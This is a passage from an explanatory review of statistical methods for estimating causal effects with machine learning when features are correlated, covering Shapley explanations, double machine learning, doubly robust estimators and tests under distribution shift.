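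Interventional values are clearly more useful than conditional values for detecting spillover. However, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that filling in features from random people again forces the model to predict for unrealistic cases, while conditional values require a further model of how the features are related. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that using interventional values for causal reasoning assumes that people could change each feature independently of the others.

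Rankings by Shapley value are also unstable when features are highly correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compares 50 models retrained on the same breast-cancer data. Two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.99, swapped in only 28%, so a stronger correlation did not always mean a less stable ranking. These figures measure variation between training runs, and a stable ranking could still be biased.

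With images, the explanation may hardly depend on what the model has learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs after adding a watermark either to 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, or to half of each. They then measured how much importance five explanation methods gave to the watermark's position in the picture. Between 61% and 70% of the variation in this importance was explained by whether the test picture contained a watermark, and at most 3% by whether the watermark had been informative in training. The experiment provides little evidence about how two correlated features share an effect, but it is a good reason not to assume that every explanation method reliably describes the model.

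### Five features, two of them correlated

Pichler and Hartig made their main simulation as simple as possible. Each dataset had 1,000 cases and five features. The first and third features had an effect of 1, the other three had no effect, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3. In one version, all five features were independent. In the other, the first two had a correlation of 0.9, so the second feature, which had no effect, closely followed one that did.

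They trained five kinds of model on each dataset:

- a random forest of 100 trees
- 140 boosted trees, using the XGBoost software
- a neural network with three hidden layers of 50 units and no added regularisation
- an elastic net, with the strength of its penalty chosen by cross-validation
- ordinary least squares, as a reference

They then calculated the ACE of every feature and averaged over many repetitions (the paper gives both 100 and 500 as the number).

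Least squares is a sensible reference because it is unbiased here in theory, and simulations support this. *The effect of collinearity and sample size on linear regression results* (2026) finds that the 95% intervals from least squares still contain the true effect about 95% of the time under extreme collinearity. However, with 100 cases and a correlation of about 0.99, the average size of the error reached 0.99. The study also reports some bias in its smaller samples, but this is probably because it averaged a limited number of very noisy estimates.

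When the features were independent, the forest underestimated the real effects, the boosted trees and the elastic net underestimated them less, and the neural network was nearly unbiased. Any regularisation would cause this kind of shrinkage, which doesn't move an effect to another feature.

When the features were correlated, spillover also appeared. It was strongest in the forest, which considers only some of the features at each split, followed by the elastic net and then the boosted trees. The neural network still gave the first feature an effect of about 1 and the second about 0. The elastic net's result is notable because its penalty was chosen by cross-validation to predict well, as an analyst would choose it in practice. The penalty was also closer to ridge than to the lasso, and ridge favours spillover.

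The network's success depended on how Pichler and Hartig trained it. When they added dropout at a rate of 0.3, its biases resembled those of the forest and the elastic net. Many practitioners use dropout or some other regularisation, so the unregularised network is not typical, as Pichler and Hartig acknowledge.

The network also failed at a correlation of 0.99, where least squares still worked. Pichler and Hartig suggest that more observations might help. More training might help too, since the network in the main simulation trained for only 320 steps (32 passes through the data in batches of 100). In a linear model, gradient descent takes ten times as long to separate two features at a correlation of 0.99 as at 0.9. This is only a rough guide to a deep network whose optimiser adjusts its own step sizes, but the failure at 0.99 may be due to stopping too soon rather than to a limit of neural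 networks. The results at 0.9 make this more plausible, because both networks and boosting separated the features only long after their predictions had become reasonably good.

Pichler and Hartig also tested *interactions*, in which one feature's effect depends on the value of another. They extended the ACE to measure how the slope for one feature changes as the other rises. They simulated 1,000 or 5,000 cases in which the outcome included the product of two features, whose correlation was either 0 or 0.9. Networks without dropout had the lowest bias of the machine-learning methods. Correlation increased the bias and more data reduced it. Linear regression had no bias, but they had given it the product of every pair of features in advance, whereas the networks and trees had to learn the interaction from the data.

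The ranking of methods fits the algebra well, and Pichler and Hartig repeated in 2024 that networks and boosted trees separate correlated effects better than forests do. Still, nearly all of this evidence comes from one 2023 preprint, which shows the sizes of the biases only in charts. The effects in the main simulation were all linear, so least squares had the right form and no other method could be expected to beat it. The simulation suggests that an unregularised network may come close to least squares on an easy problem, but not how well a network separates correlated features whose effects are curved, which is when an analyst would have most reason to use one.

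### A hundred features and little data

Regularisation is most useful when data are scarce, so Pichler and Hartig ran a second set of simulations with 100 features and 50, 100 or 600 cases. One feature had an effect of 1, another had none, and the other 98 had effects spread evenly between 0 and 1. They drew new random correlations for every dataset.

They describe these features as weakly correlated on average, which is true of individual pairs. In the distribution they used, a typical correlation is about 0.1 in either direction. But the other 99 features together predict on average 96% of each feature's variance, which inflates the variance of an estimated effect about as much as one other feature with a correlation of 0.98 would. The design therefore includes plenty of collinearity, but no two features are correlated strongly enough for one to take up the other's effect. Any effect that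 a method shifts away from a feature will be spread over many others, so the useless feature should receive little of it. Its estimated effect had only a small bias in every method.

Pichler and Hartig ran the simulations mainly to compare tuning hyperparameters for prediction with tuning them for estimating effects. *Hyperparameters* are settings that an analyst chooses before training, such as the number of layers in a network or the strength of a penalty. For each method, they drew 1,000 random combinations of hyperparameters and tried each combination on 20 simulated datasets, with sample sizes of up to 2,000. They recorded the errors in the predictions on new cases and in the estimated effect of the first feature, whose true effect was 1. They then used a random forest to predict which combination would be best for prediction and which would be best for estimating effects.

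| Setting (best for prediction / best for the effect) | 100 cases | 600 cases | 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network: hidden layers | 1 / 3 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Network: penalty | 0.020 / 0.011 | 0.019 / 0.002 | 0.019 / 0.006 |
| Boosted trees: learning rate | 0.13 / 0.33 | 0.25 / 0.39 | 0.15 / 0.39 |
| Random forest: share of features available at each split | 0.47 / 0.93 | 0.79 / 0.46 | 0.60 / 0.95 |
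| Elastic net: penalty | 0.028 / 0.018 | 0.006 / 0.009 | 0.006 / 0.009 |

The best settings for estimating the effect usually involve less regularisation. The network has a weaker penalty, the boosted trees have a higher learning rate, and the forest leaves out fewer features. Exceptions include the forest at 600 cases, where the pattern reverses. Some of these differences are probably noise, because each combination has only 20 datasets and a second model chooses the best settings.

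Pichler and Hartig then fitted each method with its best settings to 1,000 new datasets. Every machine-learning method underestimated the true effect of 1, and the bias was larger with fewer cases. The network and the elastic net had the smallest biases and the forest the largest. Least squares was unbiased with 600 cases but could not estimate 100 effects from only 50 or 100 cases. Settings chosen for the effect gave more accurate estimates on average than settings chosen for prediction, but the difference was not large.

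They find this reassuring, with good reason, because an analyst with real data doesn't know the true effects and can tune only for prediction. But they tuned for only one effect, the largest of the 100. Shrinkage distorts the estimate of a large effect most, so tuning for it favours weak regularisation. Tuning for the feature with no effect would have favoured strong regularisation, since a model that shrinks every estimate to zero estimates that effect exactly. The methods reliably identified the zero effect when data were scarce, but this is less impressive than it sounds for the same reason.

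The results were similar when they repeated the exercise with uncorrelated features, so most of the error in this design seems to come from having too little data to estimate 100 effects. This suggests that tuning for prediction does little harm when a feature has no close substitute. Assuming the same for smoking and diet would be risky, because shifting much of the effect from one to the other hardly changes the prediction error that the analyst is tuning to reduce.

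### Errors in the curve and errors in the model

Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, studied how far PD and ALE curves are from the curves that the true equation would give. They proved that the error can come from bias in the model, variation in the model between training samples, and calculating the curve from limited data.

More data for the calculation can reduce the last kind of error, but not the model's bias. For a PD curve calculated on fresh data,

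bias of the curve at s = average of the model's bias at (s, diet) over all diets.

A model bias that has the same sign for every diet therefore biases the curve in the same direction. The bias in an ALE curve is the bias in the small differences between predictions, added up along the curve. An ALE curve can be right even if all the predictions are too high by the same amount, but not if their slopes are wrong.

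One of their simulations has a pair of features with a correlation of 0.9 and an outcome that is not linear:

y = x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂ + noise.

Two more features have no effect. The slope for x₁ is 1 + x₂, so it differs between cases. PD averages over all values of x₂, which gives a straight line with a slope of 1, the same as the ACE. ALE averages only over cases with similar values of x₁. Where x₁ = 2, x₂ averages 1.8, so the ALE curve has a slope of 2.8 there, and where x₁ = −2 the slope is −0.8. Both curves are correct, because the PD curve describes what would happen if somebody set x₁ to the same value in every case, while the ALE curve describes small changes to x₁ among cases that already have about that value.

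Heiß and colleagues trained XGBoost 30 times on new data, with settings tuned for prediction, and compared its curves for x₁ with the true ones. The table gives the typical size of the bias along the curve when they trained the model on four fifths of the cases and calculated the curve from the rest. For scale, x₁ has a standard deviation of 1.

| Cases | Bias of the PD curve | Bias of the ALE curve |
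|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

With eight times as much data, the ALE curve's bias fell by nearly two thirds, but the PD curve's bias fell by less than a quarter. This is probably because even 10,000 cases include almost none with a high x₁ and a low x₂, so decision trees repeat the value of the nearest region with data. The researchers also trained a generalised additive model, which adds up smooth curves and in this study included interactions between pairs of features. With 10,000 cases, its PD curve had a bias of only 0.02. A smooth model of the right form can extrapolate well, so how far an analyst can trust a PD curve depends on the model.

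Heiß and colleagues also trained XGBoost with settings that made it overfit. This model predicted new cases worse than the tuned model, but with 1,250 cases its PD curve for x₁ was less biased (0.32, compared with 0.54). For x₂, the bias was about 0.39 for both models. This again suggests that the best settings for prediction are not always the best for estimating a particular effect. However, the overfitted model's curves varied much more between training samples, and for ALE this made its total error far larger than the tuned model's.

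Analysts disagree about whether to calculate these curves on the training data or on held-out cases. In these simulations, using the training data added almost no bias, and the larger sample made the curves more stable, especially for ALE. Averaging curves across cross-validation folds usually reduced the variance further. When features are highly correlated, these choices matter much less than the model's own bias.

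### Explanations of customer renewals

Dillon and colleagues simulated a more realistic example in which a company wants to know why customers renew a subscription. They generated 10,000 customers with eight recorded features and two hidden ones: how much a customer needs the product and how many bugs the customer has encountered. They trained XGBoost to predict renewal, then plotted its SHAP values against the true effects. They discuss five of the features in detail.

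| Feature | True effect on renewal | Effect according to SHAP | Reason for any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Positive | About right | |
| Ad spend | None | Positive | Closely follows usage and upgrades |
| Bugs reported | None | Positive | Customers who need the product report more bugs |
| Discount | Slightly positive | Negative | Sales staff give larger discounts to customers with less need |
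| Sales calls | Positive | Too small | Calls work partly through other interactions with the customer |

Only the economy's estimated effect was close to its true effect. The economy was independent of all the other features, recorded or hidden, so its effect was not mixed with theirs.

Bugs and discounts are cases of a missing confounder, the customer's need for the product.

Ad spend is a clear case of causal spillover. In the published code, it depends only on monthly usage, the time since the last upgrade and random variation. For the 90% of customers without a recent upgrade, it is monthly usage multiplied by a random number between 0.90 and 0.99, so the two have a correlation above 0.99. Since the model also had usage and upgrades as features, the best possible predictor would have ignored ad spend, but it was one of the three most important features in the XGBoost model. Dillon and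 colleagues explain that regularisation favours one feature that summarises several real causes, much as the lasso gave coffee a coefficient because it could partly replace both smoking and diet. They also note that this error is more dangerous than the one about bugs, because a company could easily believe that more advertising increases renewals but would not add bugs to please customers.

The error for sales calls comes partly from mediation and probably partly from spillover. In the simulation code, each call raises a customer's renewal score by 0.005 directly, by 0.015 through the interaction it creates, and by 0.018 by increasing the customer's need for the product. Because interactions are a mediator, even a perfect model that included them would give calls only about 60% of their total effect. According to Dillon and colleagues, XGBoost moved most of the effect to interactions. If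 so, it moved more than the 40% that mediation accounts for, and the rest is probably spillover, since calls and interactions have a correlation of about 0.94.

The SHAP values of a model trained on sales calls alone agreed better with the true effect. Leaving out the other features worked here because the simulation assigned sales calls at random, so the calls had no confounders.

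## Estimators designed for one chosen effect

Unlike the simulated sales calls, most treatments have confounders, so the controls have to stay in the analysis. Several methods estimate the effect of one chosen treatment, rather than every effect at once, and use machine learning only for supporting predictions, such as the outcome expected from the controls alone. Nobody interprets the slopes of these supporting models, so it doesn't matter how they divide an effect among correlated controls, as long as they predict well.

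### Double machine learning

Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, introduced the best-known method of this kind. To estimate the effect of diet with smoking as the control, an analyst would:

1. Split the people at random into, say, five groups.
2. Train a model on four of the groups to predict the outcome from smoking, and use it to predict the outcomes in the fifth group.
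3. Train a second model on the same four groups to predict diet from smoking, and use it to predict diets in the fifth group.
4. Repeat this for each group, so that everybody has two predictions from models that never saw them.
5. Subtract the predictions from the actual values, and regress what is left of the outcome on what is left of diet.

The slope in the last step is the estimated effect. In symbols,

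θ̂ = Σ (D − D̂)(Y − Ŷ) / Σ (D − D̂)²,

where D is diet, Y is the outcome and the hats mark predictions from smoking. The estimate is positive if people who eat worse than their smoking would suggest also have a higher risk than their smoking would suggest.

Both subtractions are necessary. Suppose diet had an effect of 1 and smoking had none. Smoking would still predict the outcome, because smokers eat badly, so subtracting the outcome predicted from smoking would remove most of diet's effect. Regressing the remainder on people's actual diets would give 0.19 instead of 1, even with perfect predictions. Regressing the remainder on the part of diet that smoking doesn't predict would give 1.

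With unpenalised linear models and no sample splitting, the procedure gives the same coefficient as an ordinary regression on smoking and diet. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) uses this equivalence to explain the method. The equivalence also means the method can improve on ordinary regression only when the supporting models are regularised or more flexible than linear models.

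### Why the two errors multiply

Return to the usual case, where smoking has an effect of 1, diet has none and their correlation is 0.9. Data are unlimited, and the analyst uses ridge with a penalty of 0.1 in both supporting models. The correct predictions would be 1 × smoking for the outcome and 0.9 × smoking for diet. Ridge divides each coefficient by 1.1, which gives 0.909 and 0.818. What is left of the outcome therefore still contains 0.091 × smoking, and what is left of diet contains 0.082 × smoking. This shared remainder makes diet look slightly harmful:

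estimate for diet = 0.091 × 0.082 / 0.197 = 0.038.

The 0.197 is the residual variance of diet. A single ridge model of both features, with the same penalty, gave diet a coefficient of 0.225, about six times as much. Penalising only smoking's coefficient, which causes regularisation-induced confounding, gave diet 0.31.

If either supporting model were exactly right, one of the two small numbers would be zero, and so would the estimate. (When the treatment does have an effect, the estimate has a further error, proportional to the square of the error in predicting the treatment.) The table shows how the bias changes with the penalty and the correlation.

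| Correlation | Penalty | Diet's estimate, one ridge model | Diet's estimate, double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.154 | 0.011 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.225 | 0.038 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.431 | 0.292 |

At a correlation of 0.9, halving the penalty reduces the single model's bias by about a third and double machine learning's by nearly three quarters. The results are less encouraging at a correlation of 0.99 (last row), where smoking leaves only 2% of diet's variance unexplained. Dividing by such a small number magnifies even a tiny product of errors.

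Chernozhukov and colleagues derive the same property for flexible models, where the bias depends on the average product of the two prediction errors. This matters because the errors of regularised models often shrink slowly as the number of cases grows. With 10,000 cases, the chance error in an estimated effect is typically around 1/√10,000, or 0.01. If each prediction is off by less than 0.1, the product is below 0.01 and the bias is small compared with the chance error. The usual benchmark is that both prediction errors should shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of cases. Ahrens and colleagues warn that standard software with default settings may not achieve this, and that no known method can if there are many controls and their relationship to the outcome has no simplifying structure.

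### Why the data are split

A flexible model fits some of the noise in its training data, which pulls each prediction towards that person's own outcome. If the analyst uses the same people for training and for the final regression, the prediction errors are related to the noise in the data. Chernozhukov and colleagues demonstrate this with an artificial model whose predictions are almost perfect except for a slight pull towards each person's own outcome. The resulting estimates were clearly biased when both stages used the same people, but centred on the truth when the people were split into separate groups. Swapping the groups' roles, which they call *cross-fitting*, lets everybody contribute to both stages.

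Ahrens and colleagues give a starker example using *instruments*, variables that influence the treatment but affect the outcome only through it. Their simulation had 1,000 cases, a true effect of zero and 200 candidate instruments, only six of which influenced the treatment. When boosted trees predicted the treatment from the instruments without cross-fitting, the average bias was 0.37 and none of 1,000 confidence intervals contained the true effect. With cross-fitting, the average bias was −0.02 and 96% of the intervals contained the true effect.

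The estimate also varies somewhat with the random split. When Ahrens and colleagues reanalyzed how hospital admission affects American households' medical spending, five splits gave estimates between $3,204 and $3,486 for one group. They recommend repeating the procedure with new splits and reporting the median estimate.

### Choosing the supporting models

The choice of learner can matter much more than the split. Ahrens and colleagues also revisited a study of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to estimate how much faster a job gets filled if it pays more. They tried 12 learners on 258,352 job postings, with controls that included the text of each job description. The estimated elasticities ranged from −3.9 to 2.1. An elasticity of −3.9 means that a 10% rise in pay would make a job fill about a third faster, while 2.1 means that it would make the job fill more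 slowly.

The disagreement is less serious than it looks. The two extreme estimates, both from neural networks, had standard errors above 3, so neither differs reliably from zero. The networks also explained less than 2% of the variation in how long jobs took to fill. Three versions of boosted trees explained about 86% of that variation and 74% of the variation in pay, and their estimates were all between −0.04 and −0.06. A weighted average of all 12 learners gave −0.054, with a standard error of 0.020.

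Test error is therefore more useful here than for a joint model, because the supporting models only need to predict. But it still can't show whether the analyst has the right controls.

### Double selection, doubly robust estimators and causal forests

The econometrician Alexandre Belloni and colleagues developed *double selection*, which applies similar reasoning to the lasso. Athey and Imbens (2016) point out in *The State of Applied Econometrics* that an ordinary lasso can drop confounders that predict the treatment well but the outcome poorly. Double selection runs one lasso to predict the outcome and another to predict the treatment, then fits an ordinary regression on the treatment and every control that either lasso kept.

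Double selection corrects the earlier example of causal greediness, in which smoking had an effect of 1 and diet an effect of 0.1. The lasso dropped diet, and refitting gave smoking a coefficient of 1.09. With smoking as the treatment, the second lasso keeps diet because its covariance with smoking is 0.9, far above the penalty of 0.2. The final regression then recovers the true effects of 1 and 0.1. A control that both lassos drop should be only weakly related to the treatment and to the outcome, so the bias from omitting it is again a product of two small numbers. However, a collider such as lung volume predicts both smoking and cancer, so both lassos would probably keep it if the analyst included it as a candidate control.

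*Doubly robust* estimators are for treatments that people either receive or don't. The analyst predicts everyone's outcome with and without the treatment, averages the difference, and then corrects it using the errors of those predictions:

effect = average of [m₁ − m₀ + T(Y − m₁)/p − (1 − T)(Y − m₀)/(1 − p)].

Here m₁ and m₀ are a person's predicted outcomes with and without treatment, T is 1 for treated people and 0 for others, and p is the propensity score, the person's probability of treatment.

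Suppose a drug has no effect and half the patients are frail. Frail patients have an illness score of 1 and the others 0. Doctors give the drug to 80% of frail patients and 20% of the others. An outcome model that ignores frailty predicts 0.8 with the drug and 0.2 without it, so the drug seems to raise the score by 0.6. With correct propensity scores, the correction is −0.6 and the estimate is zero. If the outcome model were right instead, its errors would average zero within each kind of patient, so wrong propensity scores would not bias the estimate. When both models are slightly wrong, the remaining bias again depends on the product of their errors.

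Ahrens and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on 9,915 American households, where eligibility for a workplace pension plan raised savings by $6,889 on average. They used random forests with cross-fitting. The average bias was $595 with outcome predictions alone and $756 with propensity score weighting alone. The doubly robust estimator, which combines the two, had a bias of $47, or $142 without cross-fitting. Random forests also generated the simulated data, so they may do less well on real households.

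*Causal forests* estimate how a treatment's effect differs between people. A causal tree chooses splits that separate people by treatment effect rather than by outcome. Individual effects can't be observed, so the tree compares treated and untreated people within each group. It uses half the data to choose the groups and the other half to estimate the effects within them. The forest averages many such trees. Athey and Imbens report that its estimates centre on the true effects in large samples and come with valid confidence intervals, which ordinary forests do not provide.

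### Measured confounders and overlap

All these methods assume that the analyst has measured every confounder. If nobody had recorded smoking, double machine learning would have nothing to subtract and would estimate diet's effect as 0.9. If people's reports of their smoking had a reliability of 0.8, the estimate would be 0.51, the same as with least squares, even with the best possible supporting predictions. Good prediction scores would not reveal either error, but an experiment like the randomised trials that advertisers run could.

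The methods also require *overlap*, meaning that people with the same values of the control variables must differ in their treatment. For a drug, every kind of patient needs some chance of getting it and some chance of not. If one kind of patient has a 1% chance, each one who gets the drug counts as 100 people in the doubly robust correction. For a continuous treatment such as diet, enough variation must remain after subtracting the treatment predicted from the controls. A treatment model with an R² of 0.99 would be a problem because it would leave only 1% of the variance in treatment for estimating the effect.

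### Does better prediction give better effects?

Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?*, tested whether a strong predictor also makes a good supporting model. They focused on TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data. Its developers train it in advance on synthetic datasets. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN*, report about 130 million for an earlier version than the one tested. The user gives TabPFN an entire dataset, and it predicts new cases in one pass, without further training. The synthetic datasets come from simulated causal systems, but TabPFN learns only to predict other cases from the same system, so its predictions are no more causal than those of a random forest.

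The first set of simulations had four independent confounders and a treatment that raised the outcome by 6. In the simple version, the learners' inputs were the confounders themselves, and linear and logistic regression had the correct form. In the complex version, the inputs were only nonlinear transformations of the confounders. Weckstein and colleagues used each learner inside two doubly robust estimators, with and without cross-fitting. The table shows the cross-fitted results for one of them, targeted minimum loss-based estimation (TMLE), across 200 datasets of 1,200 cases each. TMLE corrects the outcome predictions before averaging them.

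| Supporting models | Bias, simple version | Bias, complex version | 95% intervals containing the true effect, complex version |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.9% | 6.0% | 93% |
| Three ensembles of learners | 0.8% to 1.2% | 12.2% to 21.6% | 27% to 69% |
| Random forest | 8.6% | 18.9% | 47% |
| Linear and logistic regression | 0.9% | 30.2% | 5% |

TabPFN matched the correct regressions in the simple version and had much less bias than the conventional learners in the complex one. Mitra, a similar pre-trained network, had even less bias in the complex version, at 3.2%. With 5,000 cases, TabPFN's bias fell below 2%, while the ensembles' bias was still 8% to 10%. For the conventional learners, the share of intervals containing the true effect tended to fall as the sample grew, because the intervals narrowed faster than the bias shrank.

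The comparison was reasonably demanding, since two of the three ensembles had performed best in earlier studies of the same design. It also showed that a common check can mislead. After weighting by propensity scores, analysts often check whether treated and untreated people have similar values of the control variables. The logistic regression seemed to pass this check on the transformed variables, although the true confounders remained unbalanced and the estimate was badly biased.

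The second set used real data on 4,802 mothers and their children, with simulated treatments and outcomes. Weckstein and colleagues varied features such as the strength of confounding across 44 settings and generated 50 datasets of 1,000 cases for each. For the average effect, they used the 35 settings with full overlap. With cross-fitting, TabPFN's average bias in these settings was 0.8%, versus 1.6% for the next best learner. TabPFN also had the lowest typical error in all 35.

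Without cross-fitting, TabPFN sometimes failed badly because it memorised who had received the treatment. In the second set, it separated treated from untreated people almost perfectly, even though treatment was largely random according to the real propensity scores. TMLE divides by the estimated probability of the treatment a person did not receive, which was close to zero. TMLE's bias rose to 2.7%, and only 58% of its intervals contained the true effect. The other doubly robust estimator's bias stayed at 0.8%, apparently because TabPFN predicted outcomes so well, but its intervals also contained the true effect less often than they should.

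The same thing happened in the first set with only 200 cases. Cross-fitting largely solved the problem in both sets, because a model can't memorise the treatment of cases it wasn't trained on.

These results are good evidence that better supporting predictions lead to better effect estimates when the assumptions hold. The assumptions always held in the simulations because the learners had enough information to adjust for every confounder. Weckstein and colleagues did not test controls that include colliders or mediators, in which case better predictions could make the estimate worse.

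### Causal foundation models

*Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) reviews networks trained to output the effect itself. During training, a program creates a causal system, generates observational data from it, and then changes the treatment in the simulation to find the true effect. The network learns to predict that effect from the observational data alone. After training on many such systems, it can estimate an effect in a new dataset in seconds.

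Stith and colleagues write that these models match or beat leading methods that analysts train separately for each task. Their benchmark, which used two partly simulated datasets based on a job-training study, supports this for one of the three models they tested, CausalPFN. Its errors on the average effect were 17% and 24%. Double machine learning had errors of 34% and 29%, and a carefully tuned method with separate outcome models for treated and untreated people had 28% and 4%. CausalPFN took 18 seconds and the tuned method took half an hour. Simple weighting by propensity scores had smaller errors than CausalPFN on both datasets, at 15% and 8%.

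The other two models, Do-PFN and CausalFM, had errors between 88% and 95% because they shrank the estimated effect almost to zero. Their errors barely varied between datasets, so they were due to bias, not chance. Stith and colleagues cite later work by Melnychuk and colleagues, who found that some of these models are biased, probably because they were trained on simulated systems with little confounding. A model trained on data with little confounding will tend to underestimate it, which resembles the prior dogmatism that Linero described in Bayesian regression.

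Pre-training doesn't remove the need for assumptions. These models' standard setting requires measured confounders, overlap and no influence of one person's treatment on another's outcome. CausalPFN's training included only systems that met these conditions, so it has no basis for flagging data that do not. Do-PFN's training also included hidden confounders so that its estimates could reflect more uncertainty, but it was much less accurate in the benchmark.

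### An ordinary learner with causally chosen features

Pichler and Hartig prefer to train one ordinary learner on features chosen by backdoor adjustment. They consider double machine learning the most similar method, but think their own is easier to implement and understand. With a flexible learner, the analyst also doesn't have to specify every nonlinear effect and interaction in advance. Mistakes in that specification can leave some of the confounding in place, even with an unbiased method such as least squares.

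Double machine learning is less fragile than they suggest when they write that it depends only on the supporting models being unbiased. Both ridge models in the worked example were biased, yet most of the bias in the estimated effect still disappeared. A joint model lacks this protection, so its estimate depends on light regularisation, which tuning for prediction does not ensure. Pichler and Hartig's nearly unbiased network had no added regularisation, and the effects it had to learn were linear.

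Pichler and Hartig suggest using the bootstrap for confidence intervals, which refits the model on many resampled versions of the data. The bootstrap measures how much the estimate varies but not how far its average is from the truth. A forest that always moved about 0.2 of smoking's effect to diet could have a narrow interval around the wrong value.

Their approach needs the same assumptions about confounders and overlap, and it does not make every slope in the model causal. The features that satisfy the backdoor rule for smoking may include one that mediates the effect of diet, so a ministry interested in both effects might still need two models. Pichler and Hartig leave it to future research to determine which approach has the lower error on data typical of medicine, economics or ecology. Until that is known, double machine learning is the safer choice for a single treatment when the supporting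 models need much regularisation.

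## Tests on data where the correlations have changed

An analyst with real data can't compare a model's estimated effects with the true ones, but can often test its predictions on a second population, such as the patients of another hospital. If smoking and diet are less closely correlated there, errors in their estimated effects cancel less, and the predictions get worse. For example, the excess error of the earlier (0.7, 0.3) model rose from 0.018 to 0.18 when the correlation fell from 0.9 to zero.

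### Which errors a shift exposes

A test like this detects an error only if the new population differs from the old one in the direction of that error. The (0.7, 0.3) model is wrong by 0.3 × (diet − smoking). Suppose the patients of a second hospital smoke three standard deviations more than the training patients and eat three standard deviations worse. They are very unlike the training patients, but the two changes cancel, so the excess error stays at 0.018. If patients at a third hospital smoke as much as the training patients and eat only one standard deviation worse, the excess error is 0.108, six times as large. In the notation of the excess-error formula, a change of m in the features' averages adds (m'δ)², which is zero at the second hospital and 0.09 at the third.

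R² can also fall when the model's coefficients are correct. If smoking varied only half as much at the new hospital, the R² of a model with perfect coefficients would drop from 0.92 to 0.74, because there would be less variation to explain. Comparing squared errors avoids this problem, but the squared error can also rise because the outcome is noisier at the new hospital or because smoking does more harm there.

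*From Training to Deployment* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that uses data from several populations to test a trained model's features one at a time. The score measures how much the model's predictions change when a feature's values in one population are replaced with values from a reference population. If the size of the change differs between populations, the feature is classified as spurious, meaning that it predicts the outcome without causing it. In simulations that met the method's assumptions, the score separated causes from spurious features perfectly.

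Vlontzos and colleagues describe when their method fails. The score is zero for a spurious feature if the other populations are all equally far from the reference, for example one above it and one below. When the shift is weak, the score is proportional to the shift's fourth power, so halving the shift reduces the score to a sixteenth. The method can also flag a real cause, such as age, as spurious if it varies between hospitals.

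For a linear model, the feature's coefficient cancels out of the score, so the score depends only on how the feature's distribution differs between populations. Vlontzos and colleagues count this as an advantage because the method detects a spurious feature even if its coefficient is small. But coefficients of 0.3 and 0.003 get the same score, so the method can't measure how much effect has moved.

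### Models that tie on held-out data

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) made this a general concern in machine learning with *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. These models may behave very differently on a *stress test*, which checks them under conditions that the held-out data doesn't cover.

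They distinguish this from cases where even the best predictor relies on the wrong feature. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink surgeons had drawn around lesions that doctors already considered cancerous. Any model that predicted well on those photographs would use the ink, so retraining would produce the same fault. Colliders and missing confounders cause this kind of failure. With underspecification, one of the tied models may be right, but their held-out scores don't show which one, and models trained in the same way can fail in different ways.

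A simple epidemic model shows how this happens. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early data determine only this difference, so growth of 0.1 per day fits an infectious period of 5 days with β = 0.3 and one of 20 days with β = 0.15 equally well. At the peak, about 6% of the population is infected in the first case and about 30% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting started.

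Their genetic example is closer to the case of smoking and diet. A *polygenic score* is usually a linear model that predicts a trait from many genetic variants. Many of these variants are almost collinear, so researchers commonly sort them into groups and keep one representative of each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each with a different set of representatives, using data from mainly British participants in the UK Biobank. All 1,000 scores predicted about equally well for new British participants, but their accuracy varied far more for participants classed as non-British.

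The rank correlation between accuracy in the two groups was only 0.135. This alone is weak evidence, because the scores in the British test were so close that small chance differences could determine their order. The wider spread in the second group is stronger evidence. The standard software's choice of representatives was slightly better than a random one for British participants and no better for the others.

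They found the same pattern in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of the standard network ResNet-50, changing only the random seed, and 30 copies of a larger network that had already been trained on a much bigger set of images.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50: average accuracy (standard deviation between copies) | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
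| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in varied settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Two copies of ResNet-50 trained with different random seeds would differ in accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary pictures and by nearly three on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly predicted its accuracy on distorted ones. The larger network was more accurate on every test, but its copies still differed, most of all on pictures with altered contrast. Only the test in the last row uses new photographs, a more natural change than the artificial distortions, and the copies differed much less on it.

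D'Amour and colleagues point out that retraining with new seeds probably understates the problem, because it produces only some of the models that would score equally well.

Teney and colleagues later looked for larger differences. They trained several models together and penalised any two whose predictions responded to the same changes in the input. They also penalised responses to changes that never occur in natural pictures. On a task of answering questions about photographs, this produced three models that gave the same answers to most questions but relied on different parts of the picture. Some models trained this way also did better on shifted data than a normally trained one. But choosing among them still requires shifted data or expert knowledge, because their ordinary test scores are too similar.

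### A simulated lung-cancer trial

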